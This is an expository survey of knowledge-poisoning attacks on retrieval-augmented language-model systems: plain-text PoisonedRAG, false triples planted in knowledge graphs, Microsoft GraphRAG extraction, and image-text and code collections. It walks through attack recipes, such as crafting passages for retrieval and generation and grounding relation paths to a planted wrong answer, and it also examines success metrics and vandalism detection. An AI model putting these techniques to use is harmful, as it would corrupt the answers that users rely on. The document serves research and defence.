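# Poisoning knowledge graphs, image-text collections and code used for retrieval by language models

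## Retrieval, poisoning and three kinds of structured source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches an outside collection for items relevant to a question and puts them in a language model's prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Developers use RAG because a model's knowledge ends with its training data and is limited in specialist fields, and because a model makes up fewer facts when its prompt contains relevant text. Much of the material in these collections comes from sources that outsiders can add to or edit, such as Wikipedia, the open web and public code repositories.

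Poisoning exploits that openness. An attacker adds or changes material in the collection so that the system gives wrong or harmful answers, without changing the model. Researchers first developed these attacks against collections of plain text passages. Many systems now retrieve from knowledge graphs, image-text pairs or code, and it is not obvious in advance whether the added structure makes attacks harder or easier.

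### The reference attack on plain text

Plain text RAG, which papers often call naive RAG, begins with an index. To build it, the operator cuts documents into passages and runs each through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a question arrives, the retriever encodes it too, scores every stored passage by its similarity to the question (usually the cosine or dot product of the two embeddings) and keeps the k highest-scoring passages. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer.

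The similarity score does not measure whether a passage is true. A large collection also offers less protection than one might expect, because a planted passage only has to be among the k closest to one question, even if the collection contains millions of genuine passages.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack that later work builds on. The attacker picks a target question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook". A planted passage must then meet two conditions. The system must retrieve it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the target answer when the passage is its only context (the generation condition). A passage that produces the target answer alone should also have a fair chance of producing it alongside other passages.

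These requirements can conflict. A bare copy of the question is almost certain to rank high but gives the model no answer, while a convincing false story may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. To meet both requirements, Zou and colleagues first ask GPT-4 for a text of about 30 words supporting the target answer (here, a news item in which Cook leaves Apple for OpenAI), check that a model given this text produces that answer, and try again if it doesn't. This took one to three requests on average. They then put the target question in front of the story. By default, the attacker plants five such passages per question.

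With PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the target answer to 97% of 100 target questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a standard test set that draws on 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Control runs support the need for both conditions. When the attacker planted only copies of the question, the retriever fetched them all, but the success rate was 3%. When the attacker planted only the false story, about half of the planted passages reached the model and the success rate was 69%. On another test set, HotpotQA, the story alone succeeded every time because it already resembled the question closely enough to be retrieved.

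The default set-up favours the attacker. The retriever fetches five passages and the attacker plants five, so nearly all the retrieved text is usually poisoned. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added many more correct passages close to each question. The success rate of the same attack on NQ fell from 62% to 11% after a medium expansion and to 3% after a large one. Knowledge graphs may have less of this redundancy, because a single entry can be the only statement of a fact.

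### Planted facts, planted instructions and corrupted training data

An attacker who corrupts training data changes the model or the retriever. That is hard to do when the operator uses a model released by a large company, as Zou and colleagues point out. Poisoning the collection does not require access to the training data, and it works once the system has indexed the new material. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines knowledge poisoning broadly enough to cover files, graphs and agent memory, and notes that the planted content can persist across queries and sessions.

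Prompt injection is closer to poisoning, since injected text can travel through the same retriever. An injected passage gives a command, for instance to output "Tim Cook" whenever somebody asks about OpenAI's chief executive, while a poisoned passage makes a false statement that reads like ordinary content. Which works better on plain text seems to depend on the set-up. Zou and colleagues measured 62% success for injection on NQ and 97% for their own attack, PoisonedRAG, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 94% for injection and 62% for PoisonedRAG. Injection may be less effective against graphs built from text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *KEPo* that a command to ignore earlier instructions contains no meaningful entities or relations, so there is nothing in it to add to the graph.

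### Triples, captioned images and code snippets

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. The entities are the graph's nodes and the relations are its labelled edges. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, give the example of (Cardiff, locatedIn, Wales) and (Wales, containedIn, United Kingdom). Following the two triples in order gives a path from Cardiff to the United Kingdom, which shows that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom, a fact neither triple states. The relations alone, (locatedIn, containedIn), form a relation path, a template that also fits other cities.

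Each triple along a path counts as one hop, and a multi-hop question requires two or more linked facts to answer. About three in five questions in Complex WebQuestions, a test set built on the Freebase graph, are multi-hop.

An attacker can exploit the paths between facts in a knowledge graph. Zhao and colleagues use the question of which country the film *Manchester By The Sea* was shot in. One false edge from Manchester to England can complete a path to the wrong answer, the United Kingdom. An attacker can also target a link that several answers share. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet. The correct answer, like the answer to how to detect Stuxnet, depends on the fact that Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program. Replacing that fact with a false one can spoil both answers.

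Zhao and colleagues study KG-RAG, in which the graph already exists, while Liang and colleagues study GraphRAG, in which a language model first extracts the graph from text.

In an image-text collection, each stored unit is a picture with its caption. The question may also combine an image with text, such as a photograph of the White House and a request to name the building. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who wants the answer "Buckingham Palace" can plant the same photograph with text supporting that name. Both PoisonedRAG conditions still apply, but the similarity score now covers image and text together.

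A code collection holds snippets, which a system can match to a developer's description of the task. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, mention the C function *gets*, which reads a line of input without checking its length. A snippet described as reading user input might call *gets* and still work as described. The generation condition is therefore different for code, because the snippet contains no false claim and the model only has to reuse an unsafe pattern that works.

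### What the attacker can reach

Most studies assume that the attacker can only add new text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls this insert-only access, meaning that the attacker can neither read nor delete what the collection already holds. The attacker can add text by ordinary means, such as editing Wikipedia, publishing a fake news story or putting up a web page that a crawler will pick up. In a company's private collection, an insider could add the text.

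Other attackers edit existing text. The attack in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes a few words in sources the system already trusts, without adding any documents. These edits are harder to notice, but the attacker has to know which words matter. Wen and colleagues describe their attacker as having partial knowledge and no view of the finished graph. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparisons because they read it as requiring full view of the database.

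An attacker can also write triples directly into the graph, without going through text. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker add at most 20 triples per question, using only entities and relations already in the graph. They don't let the attacker delete anything, on the grounds that public graphs such as Wikidata often require extra permissions for deletion.

The deepest access is to what the system has computed and stored. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats the vector index, the retriever and the ranking function as targets separate from the documents. Some graph systems also store model-written summaries of groups of linked entities. An attacker who can rewrite an index or a summary has probably already breached the operator's systems, and Zhang and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can modify a retriever.

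The term "black-box" covers different levels of attacker access in different papers. For Zou and colleagues, the attacker cannot even query the retriever or the model. Chen and colleagues allow queries to the finished system, and Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker to read the entire graph.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attack succeeds, so it depends on how success is defined. In a targeted attack, success means that the attacker's chosen wrong answer appears in the reply. Zou and colleagues check whether the reply contains that answer as a string. This test would also count a reply that mentions the target answer, such as "Tim Cook", only to reject it, although their manual check gave broadly similar figures (92% by hand and 97% by string matching, with GPT-4 on NQ).

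An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which is one of the two definitions Liang and colleagues use. Under a looser test, the attack succeeds whenever the correct string is missing, so refusals and correct answers in unexpected wording also count.

The choice can change the apparent size of an effect severalfold. Zhao and colleagues attacked RoG, a system that retrieves paths from a graph, on 1,628 questions over Freebase. Nearly half of those questions have more than one correct answer.

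| Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer appears | 85.9% | 75.6% |
| The top-ranked answer is correct | 79.6% | 48.5% |
| The set of answers is exactly right | 45.8% | 8.9% |
| The top-ranked answer is one the attacker chose | – | 42.8% |

A reader could therefore summarize the same experiment as a loss of ten percentage points, an 81% fall in exact matches or a targeted success rate of 43%.

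Untargeted figures also have a floor, because they include questions the system gets wrong without an attack. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with no attack, its untargeted rate is already 20%. If an attack then brings the number of wrong answers to 60, including the original 20, the reported rate is 60%, but the attack spoiled only 40 answers. On a targeted measure the floor is usually near zero, because a system that errs by itself will seldom give the attacker's particular answer. It can be higher when the attacker picks a mistake that the system tends to make anyway.

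In code generation, the rate of vulnerable output is high even without poisoning. Lin and colleagues tested four models with an embedding-based retriever and found that 18–29% of the generated code was vulnerable with no poison in the collection and 34–48% with one poisoned example per request. CodeLlama had the highest rate under attack, rising 19 percentage points from 29% to 48%. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and manual inspection found its judgments correct 77–81% of the time.

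A conditional rate removes the floor by leaving out questions that the system got wrong to begin with:

conditional rate = successes among questions answered correctly before the attack ÷ all questions answered correctly before the attack

In the worked example that is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Chen and colleagues report both this conditional rate and the plain rate, using a targeted definition of success. Their single-question attack on Microsoft GraphRAG, the original system of that kind, had a plain rate of 70.3% and a conditional rate of 59.2% on questions about stories when the system answered from the entities and relations nearest the question. The attack therefore succeeded more often on questions the system already failed. The opposite was true of CorruptRAG, an attack designed for plain text, which had a plain rate of 34.2% and a conditional rate of 46.3% on medical questions.

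Even targeted success rates for the same attack on the same test set can differ. PoisonedRAG scored 97% on NQ in the original paper and 62% in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Retrieval scores were the same in both (0.96), so the difference must come from later stages or from the choice of questions and target answers.

Researchers studying jailbreaking, the practice of getting models to produce forbidden content, have examined the problem more closely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for soundly comparing success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity validly. They liken the usual failure to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues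 (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges on identical outputs and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Judging whether an output is harmful is harder than checking which chief executive it names, so the spread for factual questions is probably smaller. Still, experiments that run the same attack on both text-based and graph-based systems, with the same questions and judge, give more reliable evidence of how the two compare.

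## False triples inserted directly into a knowledge graph

A false triple asserts a relation that does not hold between its two entities. An attacker with write access to a knowledge graph can insert one directly, without writing a passage and hoping that a model extracts the intended fact from it. How likely someone is to notice depends on the kind of falsehood. One example is the earlier question about where *Manchester By The Sea* was filmed. The correct answer is the United States, since the crew shot it in Massachusetts.

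A triple that gives Albert Einstein as the filming location is false and implausible. A rule about which types of entity a relation may connect would reject it, because a person cannot be a location; a later section covers such rules. A triple that gives France as the location is false but type-correct, so an editor would have to know something about the film to object. A triple such as (Manchester, locatedIn, England) is even harder to spot, because England does have a Manchester. But if the node stands for the town in Massachusetts, the triple is false and completes a misleading chain from the film to the United Kingdom.

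### Attacks on models trained on the graph

Researchers studied false triples well before language models began to read graphs. Their first targets were knowledge graph embeddings, models that learn a vector for every entity and relation and use these vectors to guess missing triples, a task known as link prediction. TransE, one of the simplest, adjusts its vectors during training so that for each triple in the graph

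head vector + relation vector ≈ tail vector

The model scores a triple that is not in the graph by how close the sum of its head and relation vectors is to its tail vector. An entity's vector has to fit all the triples that contain the entity, so an attacker can move the vector by adding or removing a few of those triples.

The first systematic study was *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019). They calculated which change in an entity's vector would make a chosen fact look less plausible, then ranked possible additions and deletions by how far each would move the vector in that direction. On WN18, a graph of word meanings, TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten 70% of the time before the attack. Deleting one triple per target fact cut this to 26%, while adding six cut it only to 53%. The damage was smaller on FB15K, an extract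 from Freebase, where four deletions cut the rate from 49% to 37% and eight additions cut it to 42%. The researchers attribute the difference to entities in FB15K having more triples each, so that changing a few moves their vectors less. Redundancy seems to protect a graph much as extra correct passages protected plain text RAG.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, exploited regularities that the models learn from the graph. To make a model less likely to predict that A has relation r to B, the attacker promotes a rival, C, by inserting the reversed triple (C, r, A). A model that scores a relation similarly in both directions will then also rate (A, r, C) higher. Against DistMult, another embedding model, this lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct entity's rank) from 0.90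 to 0.57. Two-step chains of false triples had much less effect, and against TransE they raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.36 to 0.53. A companion paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021), describes attacks that identify the existing triples with the most influence on a prediction and delete them or add corrupted versions.

Later work moved from single missing triples to questions with several conditions, such as which treatment suits a disease that presents with a sore throat. In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) assumed that the attacker has a partial copy of the graph, with half of the facts in the medical case. The attacker trains a stand-in system on this copy, calculates vectors that would produce the chosen answer, and searches for triples that would bring the real vectors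 close to them. The attacker uses only triples whose relation already links entities of the same two categories in the graph. Poisoned triples alone raised the share of sore-throat questions with "throat lozenges" among the top five treatments from 10% to 86%, while accuracy on other questions fell by less than five percentage points.

These methods do not carry over directly to language models. They change the vectors that a model learns from the graph, but KG-RAG does not retrain the language model when a triple changes. The model instead receives the retrieved triples as input, usually as text. A triple chosen for its effect on a vector may convey little as text. For example, the reversed triple (C, r, A) does not state the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A language model may also disregard a triple that contradicts what it learned in training, whereas an embedding model learns only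 from the graph.

Many of the older attacks also require access that an outsider would lack. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, point out that targeted attacks assumed knowledge of both the test triples and the learned embeddings. They dropped both assumptions and found that adding triples harmed most of the seven embedding models they tested less than deleting triples did.

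### Building a path to a wrong answer

In *RAG Safety*, the 2025 study of KG-RAG introduced earlier, Zhao and colleagues replace the vector calculations with language models that predict how a system will search the graph. For each question, the attack has four steps.

1. **Choose wrong answers.** The attacker asks GPT-4 for five names that are incorrect but sound plausible or confusing, and matches them to entities in the graph, repeating the request if necessary. The attacker does not know the correct answer and relies on GPT-4 to avoid it. For the film question, "United Kingdom" would do.
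2. **Predict relation paths.** A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on paths from Freebase, proposes sequences of relations that could lead from the entity in the question to an answer. For the film, one might be (filming location, country).
3. **Ground the path up to its last step.** Starting from the question's entity, the attacker follows every relation except the last through triples that already exist. This leads from the film to the town.
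4. **Attach the wrong answer.** The attacker inserts a triple that joins the entity reached in this way to the wrong answer by the last relation, here (Manchester-by-the-Sea, country, United Kingdom).

Every link in the path except the last is genuine, so a retriever that follows the usual relations will arrive at the false triple. If the graph has no triples that match the start of the path, or too few places to attach an answer, the attacker picks a random entity as a bridge and inserts both the link to it and the link from it to the wrong answer.

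The published illustration of the film question differs slightly from this procedure. Its false edge, from Manchester to England, is in the middle of the path, and the step from England to the United Kingdom is true. Such an edge is harder to detect because it doesn't contain the final answer, whereas the procedure always puts the wrong answer in the last triple. If the path has only one relation, there is nothing to ground, and the attack inserts a wrong answer next to the question's entity. One-hop questions make up 65% of WebQSP, the smaller of the two test sets, and 41% of Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), so much of the measured effect may come from false facts without a misleading chain.

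In another example, the question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. Before the attack, the system RoG retrieved a path from Bachelet through her nationality to Chile and on to Spanish. Afterwards it also retrieved paths from Chile to Italian, Portuguese, French, German and Dutch, as well as one that made Bachelet a German national. The final answer listed Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order, and left out Portuguese and Dutch. The planted triple linking Chile to German is "false" only by the test set's answer key, since a small German-speaking community lives in southern Chile.

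The insertion-only limits allow 20 triples per question, four for each of the five wrong answers. Each question's part of the graph holds about 4,200 triples on average, so the insertions add roughly half a percent. Allowing more than four triples per wrong answer made little difference. The limits keep the number of edits small but do not make the edits consistent with one another. Five rival answers attached to one entity could look odd to an editor, particularly for a relation that normally has a single value.

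### Results on four systems

Zhao and colleagues attacked every question in WebQSP, the test set behind the RoG figures given earlier, and all 3,531 questions in CWQ. Their four target systems use the graph in different ways:

- RoG uses the fine-tuned Llama 2 model both to plan relation paths and to answer from what it finds along them.
- GCR has a smaller graph-trained model propose paths and candidate answers, from which GPT-3.5 makes the final choice.
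- SubgraphRAG scores triples one by one and lists the best in GPT-3.5's prompt.
- G-retriever selects a connected piece of the graph and passes it to the language model as a vector.

As a baseline, the researchers inserted 20 random triples per question, each linking the question's entity to an arbitrary entity. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are returned).

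| System | WebQSP, no attack | WebQSP, random triples | WebQSP, attack | CWQ, no attack | CWQ, random triples | CWQ, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | – | – | – |

G-retriever has no CWQ figures because processing that data would have taken over 100 hours.

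On WebQSP, random triples lower scores by at most three points, so nearly all of the damage comes from the choice of triples. That is less clear on CWQ, where random triples account for over two-fifths of GCR's loss. In RoG's large drop on WebQSP, precision fell by 40 points and recall by only 12, so RoG still found most of the correct answers but mixed them with wrong ones.

RoG may be an unusually easy target. The attack predicts relation paths with the same fine-tuned model that RoG uses to plan its search, so the predicted paths should closely match the ones RoG follows. Zhao and colleagues still consider the setting black-box because the model is public and the attacker never queries the deployed system. That is reasonable for a system built from public parts, but RoG's figures probably overstate the risk to a system whose path planner the attacker cannot obtain.

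Most of the gap between RoG and GCR seems to come from what each system gives the language model. In another of the researchers' experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers from RoG's retrieved paths, and F1 on WebQSP still fell by 36%, from 56.5 to 36.2. GCR, with GPT-3.5 also making its final choice, lost 10%. These results cast doubt on the researchers' own explanation, which is that the gap arises because GCR leaves the final choice to a general-purpose model.

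The retrieval condition was easy to meet. In RoG and SubgraphRAG, the two systems that the researchers examined in detail, the retrieved material included at least one planted triple for over 90% of attacked questions. The generation condition was harder to meet. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one. When a planted answer appeared in a reply, it usually took up a large share of the text.

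The targeted results are also modest outside RoG. One of the attacker's answers came first for 43% of questions with RoG on each test set, but for 14–19% with the other three systems on WebQSP. On CWQ the rates were 19% for GCR and 29% for SubgraphRAG, even though both lost less accuracy on CWQ than on WebQSP. Perhaps planted answers often replaced answers that were already wrong, which would raise the targeted rate without lowering accuracy. All these rates are far below the 97% that PoisonedRAG reached on plain text, but the comparison is loose. PoisonedRAG could fill nearly all of the retrieved context with its own passages, while here the false triples had to compete with genuine ones.

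Zhao and colleagues also conclude that language models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. They compared six models on identical paths retrieved by RoG. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model had the best F1 (70.3) and an ordinary Llama 2 model had the worst (41.0). The attack lowered these scores by 32 and 18 points, the largest and smallest losses of the six. But a model that starts higher has more to lose, and the two losses were almost equal as shares of the starting score, at 46% and 44%. GPT-4 lost 39% of its F1. When only the top-ranked answer was counted, GPT-4 lost a larger share of its score than the fine-tuned model, 47% against 39%. The results support the claim that scores fall further in models with stronger graph reasoning, but not that these models end up giving worse answers. The fine-tuned model still had the highest F1 under attack, though by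 less than a point.

### Older models that hardly used the graph

Earlier experiments seem to show the opposite. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested two models that answered multiple-choice questions with a text encoder and a separate network for reading ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained each model on the intact graph, froze it, and then altered every edge. In separate runs, they swapped relations between edges, replaced each relation with an unlikely one, redirected edges to unrelated entities, or deleted all but ten edges.

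On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the models scored 66.8% and 68.0% with the intact graph and 62.0% without any graph. With altered graphs, they scored between 66.6% and 67.6%. They still scored 66.8% and 67.6% when all but ten edges were deleted, although ten edges cannot contain the facts these questions require.

In another control, the researchers replaced the graph network's output with zeros. The models still scored 64.8% and 66.4%, so they kept more than half of the graph's apparent benefit. That part must have come from something else about the larger models or their training.

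The models did make some use of the graph on the other test set, CommonsenseQA. The intact graph raised accuracy from 53.4% to about 57%, and each of the simple alterations removed the entire gain. Raman and colleagues then trained a program to choose replacement relations that changed the graph's meaning as much as possible while preserving accuracy. With every relation replaced this way, the models kept about half of the gain (55.2% and 55.5%). They were evidently using some signal in the graph other than the meaning a person would read in the triples.

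A system can therefore look robust to poisoning because it barely uses the source. A model that gains only four points from its graph has little to lose from false triples. KG-RAG systems are more exposed because they are built to answer largely from what they retrieve. The two sets of results don't directly conflict, though, because Raman and colleagues were not trying to produce a particular wrong answer, and the closest equivalent in the KG-RAG study, the random triples, also did little harm on WebQSP. Running the four KG-RAG systems without a graph would show how much each depends on it, and whether G-retriever lost little because it resists false triples or because it makes little use of the graph.

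### Who can edit a public graph

Wikidata is the obvious target for such an attack because the public can edit it and search engines, voice assistants and AI systems draw on it. False edits to it have already reached users. In October 2017, Apple's Siri told people that the national anthem of Bulgaria was the pop song "Despacito", as Segarra (2017) reported in *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) traces the answer to a vandalized Wikidata entry. The triple was absurd but type-correct, because an anthem is a song.

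The following year, Siri told users that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died on July 2. According to Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead*, a Wikidata user had added a date of death, and the error seems to have lasted less than a day. Lee was 95, so the claim was plausible as well as type-correct. Neither case involved a language model, but in both, a single edit passed from the graph to the public unchecked.

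Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for volunteers to inspect individually, so they use software to rank edits by the risk of vandalism. Trokhymovych and colleagues, some of whom work for the organizations behind Wikidata, built a new detector that turns each edit into text and scores it using a language model and data about the editor. Volunteers using it would have to review 4% of edits to catch 70% of vandalism, 9% to catch 90%, and 29% to catch 99%. With the production system at the time, they had to review 55% to catch 99%.

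The steep rise suggests that most vandalism is easy to recognize but that a small share looks much like ordinary editing. A careful attacker would try to make edits like these. The detector learned from edits that other people had reversed, so a false triple that nobody noticed would have counted as a good edit, both in training and in the main test. In a smaller test, where an experienced editor judged the edits, the detector did about as well. An established account would probably help the attacker, because the score depends partly on the account's age and whether the editor is anonymous.

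The KG-RAG experiments may understate what an attacker can do on Wikidata, because their attacker cannot delete triples. Trokhymovych and colleagues treat removing and altering triples as ordinary kinds of edit, which their detector has to handle alongside insertions. An attacker who replaced a true triple would also remove the competing evidence that still let RoG find most of the correct answers. In the embedding experiments, deletions generally did more damage than additions.

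False triples can enter a graph through outside data as well as through open editing. Xi and colleagues note that operators of cybersecurity graphs need new threat reports quickly and often take them from open sources. Medical graphs depend more on curated material, but their operators also add third-party data as the graphs grow.

In the KG-RAG study, researchers inserted false triples into preprocessed extracts of Freebase, which Google closed to edits in 2015, rather than into a live graph. Each extract contained only what lies within a set distance of a question's main entity. The false triples therefore didn't have to survive review by editors, and they competed for retrieval with a few thousand others rather than all of Freebase. On Wikidata, a false triple would also have to remain in place until a system read it. A service that queries the live graph might read it within hours. A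 system that works from a downloaded copy would pick up the triple only if the download happened before editors removed it, but would then keep it until the next download.

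## How poisoned text becomes part of an extracted graph

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft GraphRAG. In GraphRAG, an attacker who can only add text does not directly control the triples, because a language model extracts entities and relations from the planted passage when the operator builds the graph. Retrieval then works mainly on the model's output, so a passage designed to resemble a question may no longer benefit from that resemblance.

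### From text to nodes and edges

Indexing begins by cutting documents into chunks, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Edge and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. With larger chunks, there are fewer to process, but the model misses more of their content. On HotpotQA texts, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity mentions from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token ones. To compensate, the system can ask the model whether it missed any entities and, if it answers yes, prompt it to try again.

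For each chunk, the model lists the entities and gives each a name, type and short description. It then lists the pairs of entities that are clearly related, describes each relation in a sentence and scores its strength. Unlike relations in Freebase, these have no fixed labels, and their descriptions can go beyond the text. In one of Edge and colleagues' examples, a news item reports that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have just started trading. In the extracted relation, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until it went public, which the item only implies.

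The system next merges repeated mentions of an entity into one node. Edge and colleagues required the names to match exactly, and Microsoft's documentation, *Indexing Dataflow*, says the types must match too. The system also merges relations that join the same two entities. *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step (Part 1/2)*, an engineering post from the German media company Bertelsmann, follows the process on a novel. The character Jon appears in 82 chunks, so the model wrote 82 descriptions of him. "Jon Márquez" is the same man but became a separate node.

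Finally, the model condenses all the descriptions of each entity or relation into one. Microsoft's software prompts it to keep the distinct information from every description, so a false detail can end up in the same paragraph as true ones. Later steps group the nodes into communities and summarise each community.

Planted text has no effect until the operator runs this process again. According to Liang and colleagues, GraphRAG needs complete re-indexing whenever the collection changes. Indexing about a million tokens of podcast transcripts took Edge and colleagues 281 minutes, so some operators may re-index rarely.

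### What local search gives the model

Local search answers questions about particular entities. The system encodes the question, compares it with the stored description of every entity and keeps the closest matches, ten by default in Microsoft's *Local Search Example* (2024). It then collects the relations attached to those entities. A relation between two selected entities takes priority over one that leads to an unselected entity. Within the first group, the order depends on degree, the number of edges a node has:

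relation rank = degree of one entity + degree of the other

According to Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step (Part 2/2)*, the system ranks relations that lead outside the selected set by how many links the outside entity has to selected entities, and breaks ties by the sum of degrees. It adds relations until the available space is full.

By default, the context holds up to 12,000 tokens. Entities and relations get 40% of that and community summaries get 10%. The other half goes to chunks of the original documents from which the system extracted the selected entities. A planted passage can therefore reach the answering model both as part of the graph and as verbatim text.

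Other systems rank differently. According to Chen and colleagues, the local search in LightRAG, a lighter alternative, compares the question with individual entities and edges. HippoRAG 2 matches the question to triples, uses a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and spreads scores through the graph with personalized PageRank. This algorithm gives higher scores to nodes that a random walk visits often when it repeatedly restarts from nodes related to the question.

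### Where the Stuxnet passage can be lost

Liang and colleagues explain the effect on PoisonedRAG using the earlier question of how to mitigate Stuxnet. The correct answer needs two links, one from Stuxnet to DLL injection and another from DLL injection to a measure called Behavior Prevention on Endpoint. A PoisonedRAG passage would state the question and then falsely name Network Intrusion Prevention and User Training as the mitigations.

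The copied question adds little to a graph, because a question states no relation between entities. The false sentence should still produce two relations, one from Stuxnet to each false mitigation, but the model may omit them because no default entity type suits a defensive measure. According to Bertelsmann, the default types are places, people, events and organizations. An operator with a cybersecurity collection would probably add suitable types, which would also make the false mitigations easier to extract.

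Relations are also more likely to be omitted when one chunk contains several statements. Liang and colleagues tested their own attack with the planted texts spread across different chunks. Without this step, success fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points, which they attribute to missed relations. The drop is small, but the attack was designed for graphs.

If the chunk also contains the truth, the model may record only the truth. Liang and colleagues report that it tends to write accurate descriptions when original and planted text appear together, even with randomness in its output turned off. By default, Microsoft's software does not let a chunk run across two documents, so a planted web page would normally have chunks of its own. Original and planted text are more likely to share a chunk when an attacker inserts a false sentence into an existing article.

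A planted claim can still be lost when the system merges descriptions of the same entity. If Stuxnet appeared in as many chunks as Jon does in the novel, five planted descriptions would be among 87 that the model condensed into one. User Training might have only planted descriptions, so the false claim would be more likely to remain in its merged description.

The ranking of relations can also place the passage's false relation below the true one. The scores of the true relation, from Stuxnet to DLL injection, and the false one, from Stuxnet to User Training, both include Stuxnet's degree, so their order depends on the other entity's degree. If DLL injection has forty edges and User Training has one, the true relation ranks higher. Planting five copies doesn't change this, because the copies merge into a single edge and the default ranking ignores that edge's greater weight.

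This disadvantage may be smaller than Liang and colleagues suggest. If a security collection already mentions User Training often, its node would be well connected. Nodes with one edge are also not unusual. The graph that Edge and colleagues built from news articles had 15,754 nodes and 19,520 edges, an average degree of about 2.5. A low rank also matters only if the space runs out. Because User Training's description would mention mitigating Stuxnet, local search might well select that entity, which would put the false relation in the priority group, while the description of Behavior Prevention on Endpoint might not mention Stuxnet.

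The planted relations can also end up outside the relevant part of the graph. If the passage calls the malware "the Stuxnet worm" and the rest of the collection calls it "Stuxnet", exact matching creates two nodes. The same can happen if the model gives the two mentions different types. Chen and colleagues argue that conventional poison often forms small, disconnected communities because it lacks links to existing knowledge. The Stuxnet passage avoids this if it uses the collection's name for the malware.

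### How much success PoisonedRAG loses

Liang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG on four sets of about 300 multi-hop questions. One came from MuSiQue, a public test set of such questions, and the others covered geography, medicine and cybersecurity. The attack planted five passages of up to 30 tokens per question, and both graph systems used GPT-4o-mini.

| Questions | Plain text RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
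|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

The attack did worse on both graph systems every time, by about 10 to 34 percentage points, but it still succeeded on more than half of the questions. Liang and colleagues inferred the causes from the system's design and did not count how many passages were lost at each step. The results therefore support the claim that a graph weakens the attack, but they do not show which step is responsible.

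Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a successful attack. Plain text RAG is often weak on multi-hop questions, so ordinary errors may account for part of its higher success rate. However, their later comparison of targeted attacks lists exactly the same PoisonedRAG figures for GraphRAG. Either every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted, or the two tables measure the same thing.

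Chen and colleagues' targeted results don't have this ambiguity, and the drop is even larger. Averaged over three test sets, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 79.8% of questions with plain text RAG, 45.6% with HippoRAG 2, 40.1% with GraphRAG's local search and 33.1% with LightRAG's. To save money, they ran nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of Microsoft's system. Most of the variation came from questions about clinical guidelines, where success fell from 72.2% with plain text RAG to 15.2% with GraphRAG's local search.

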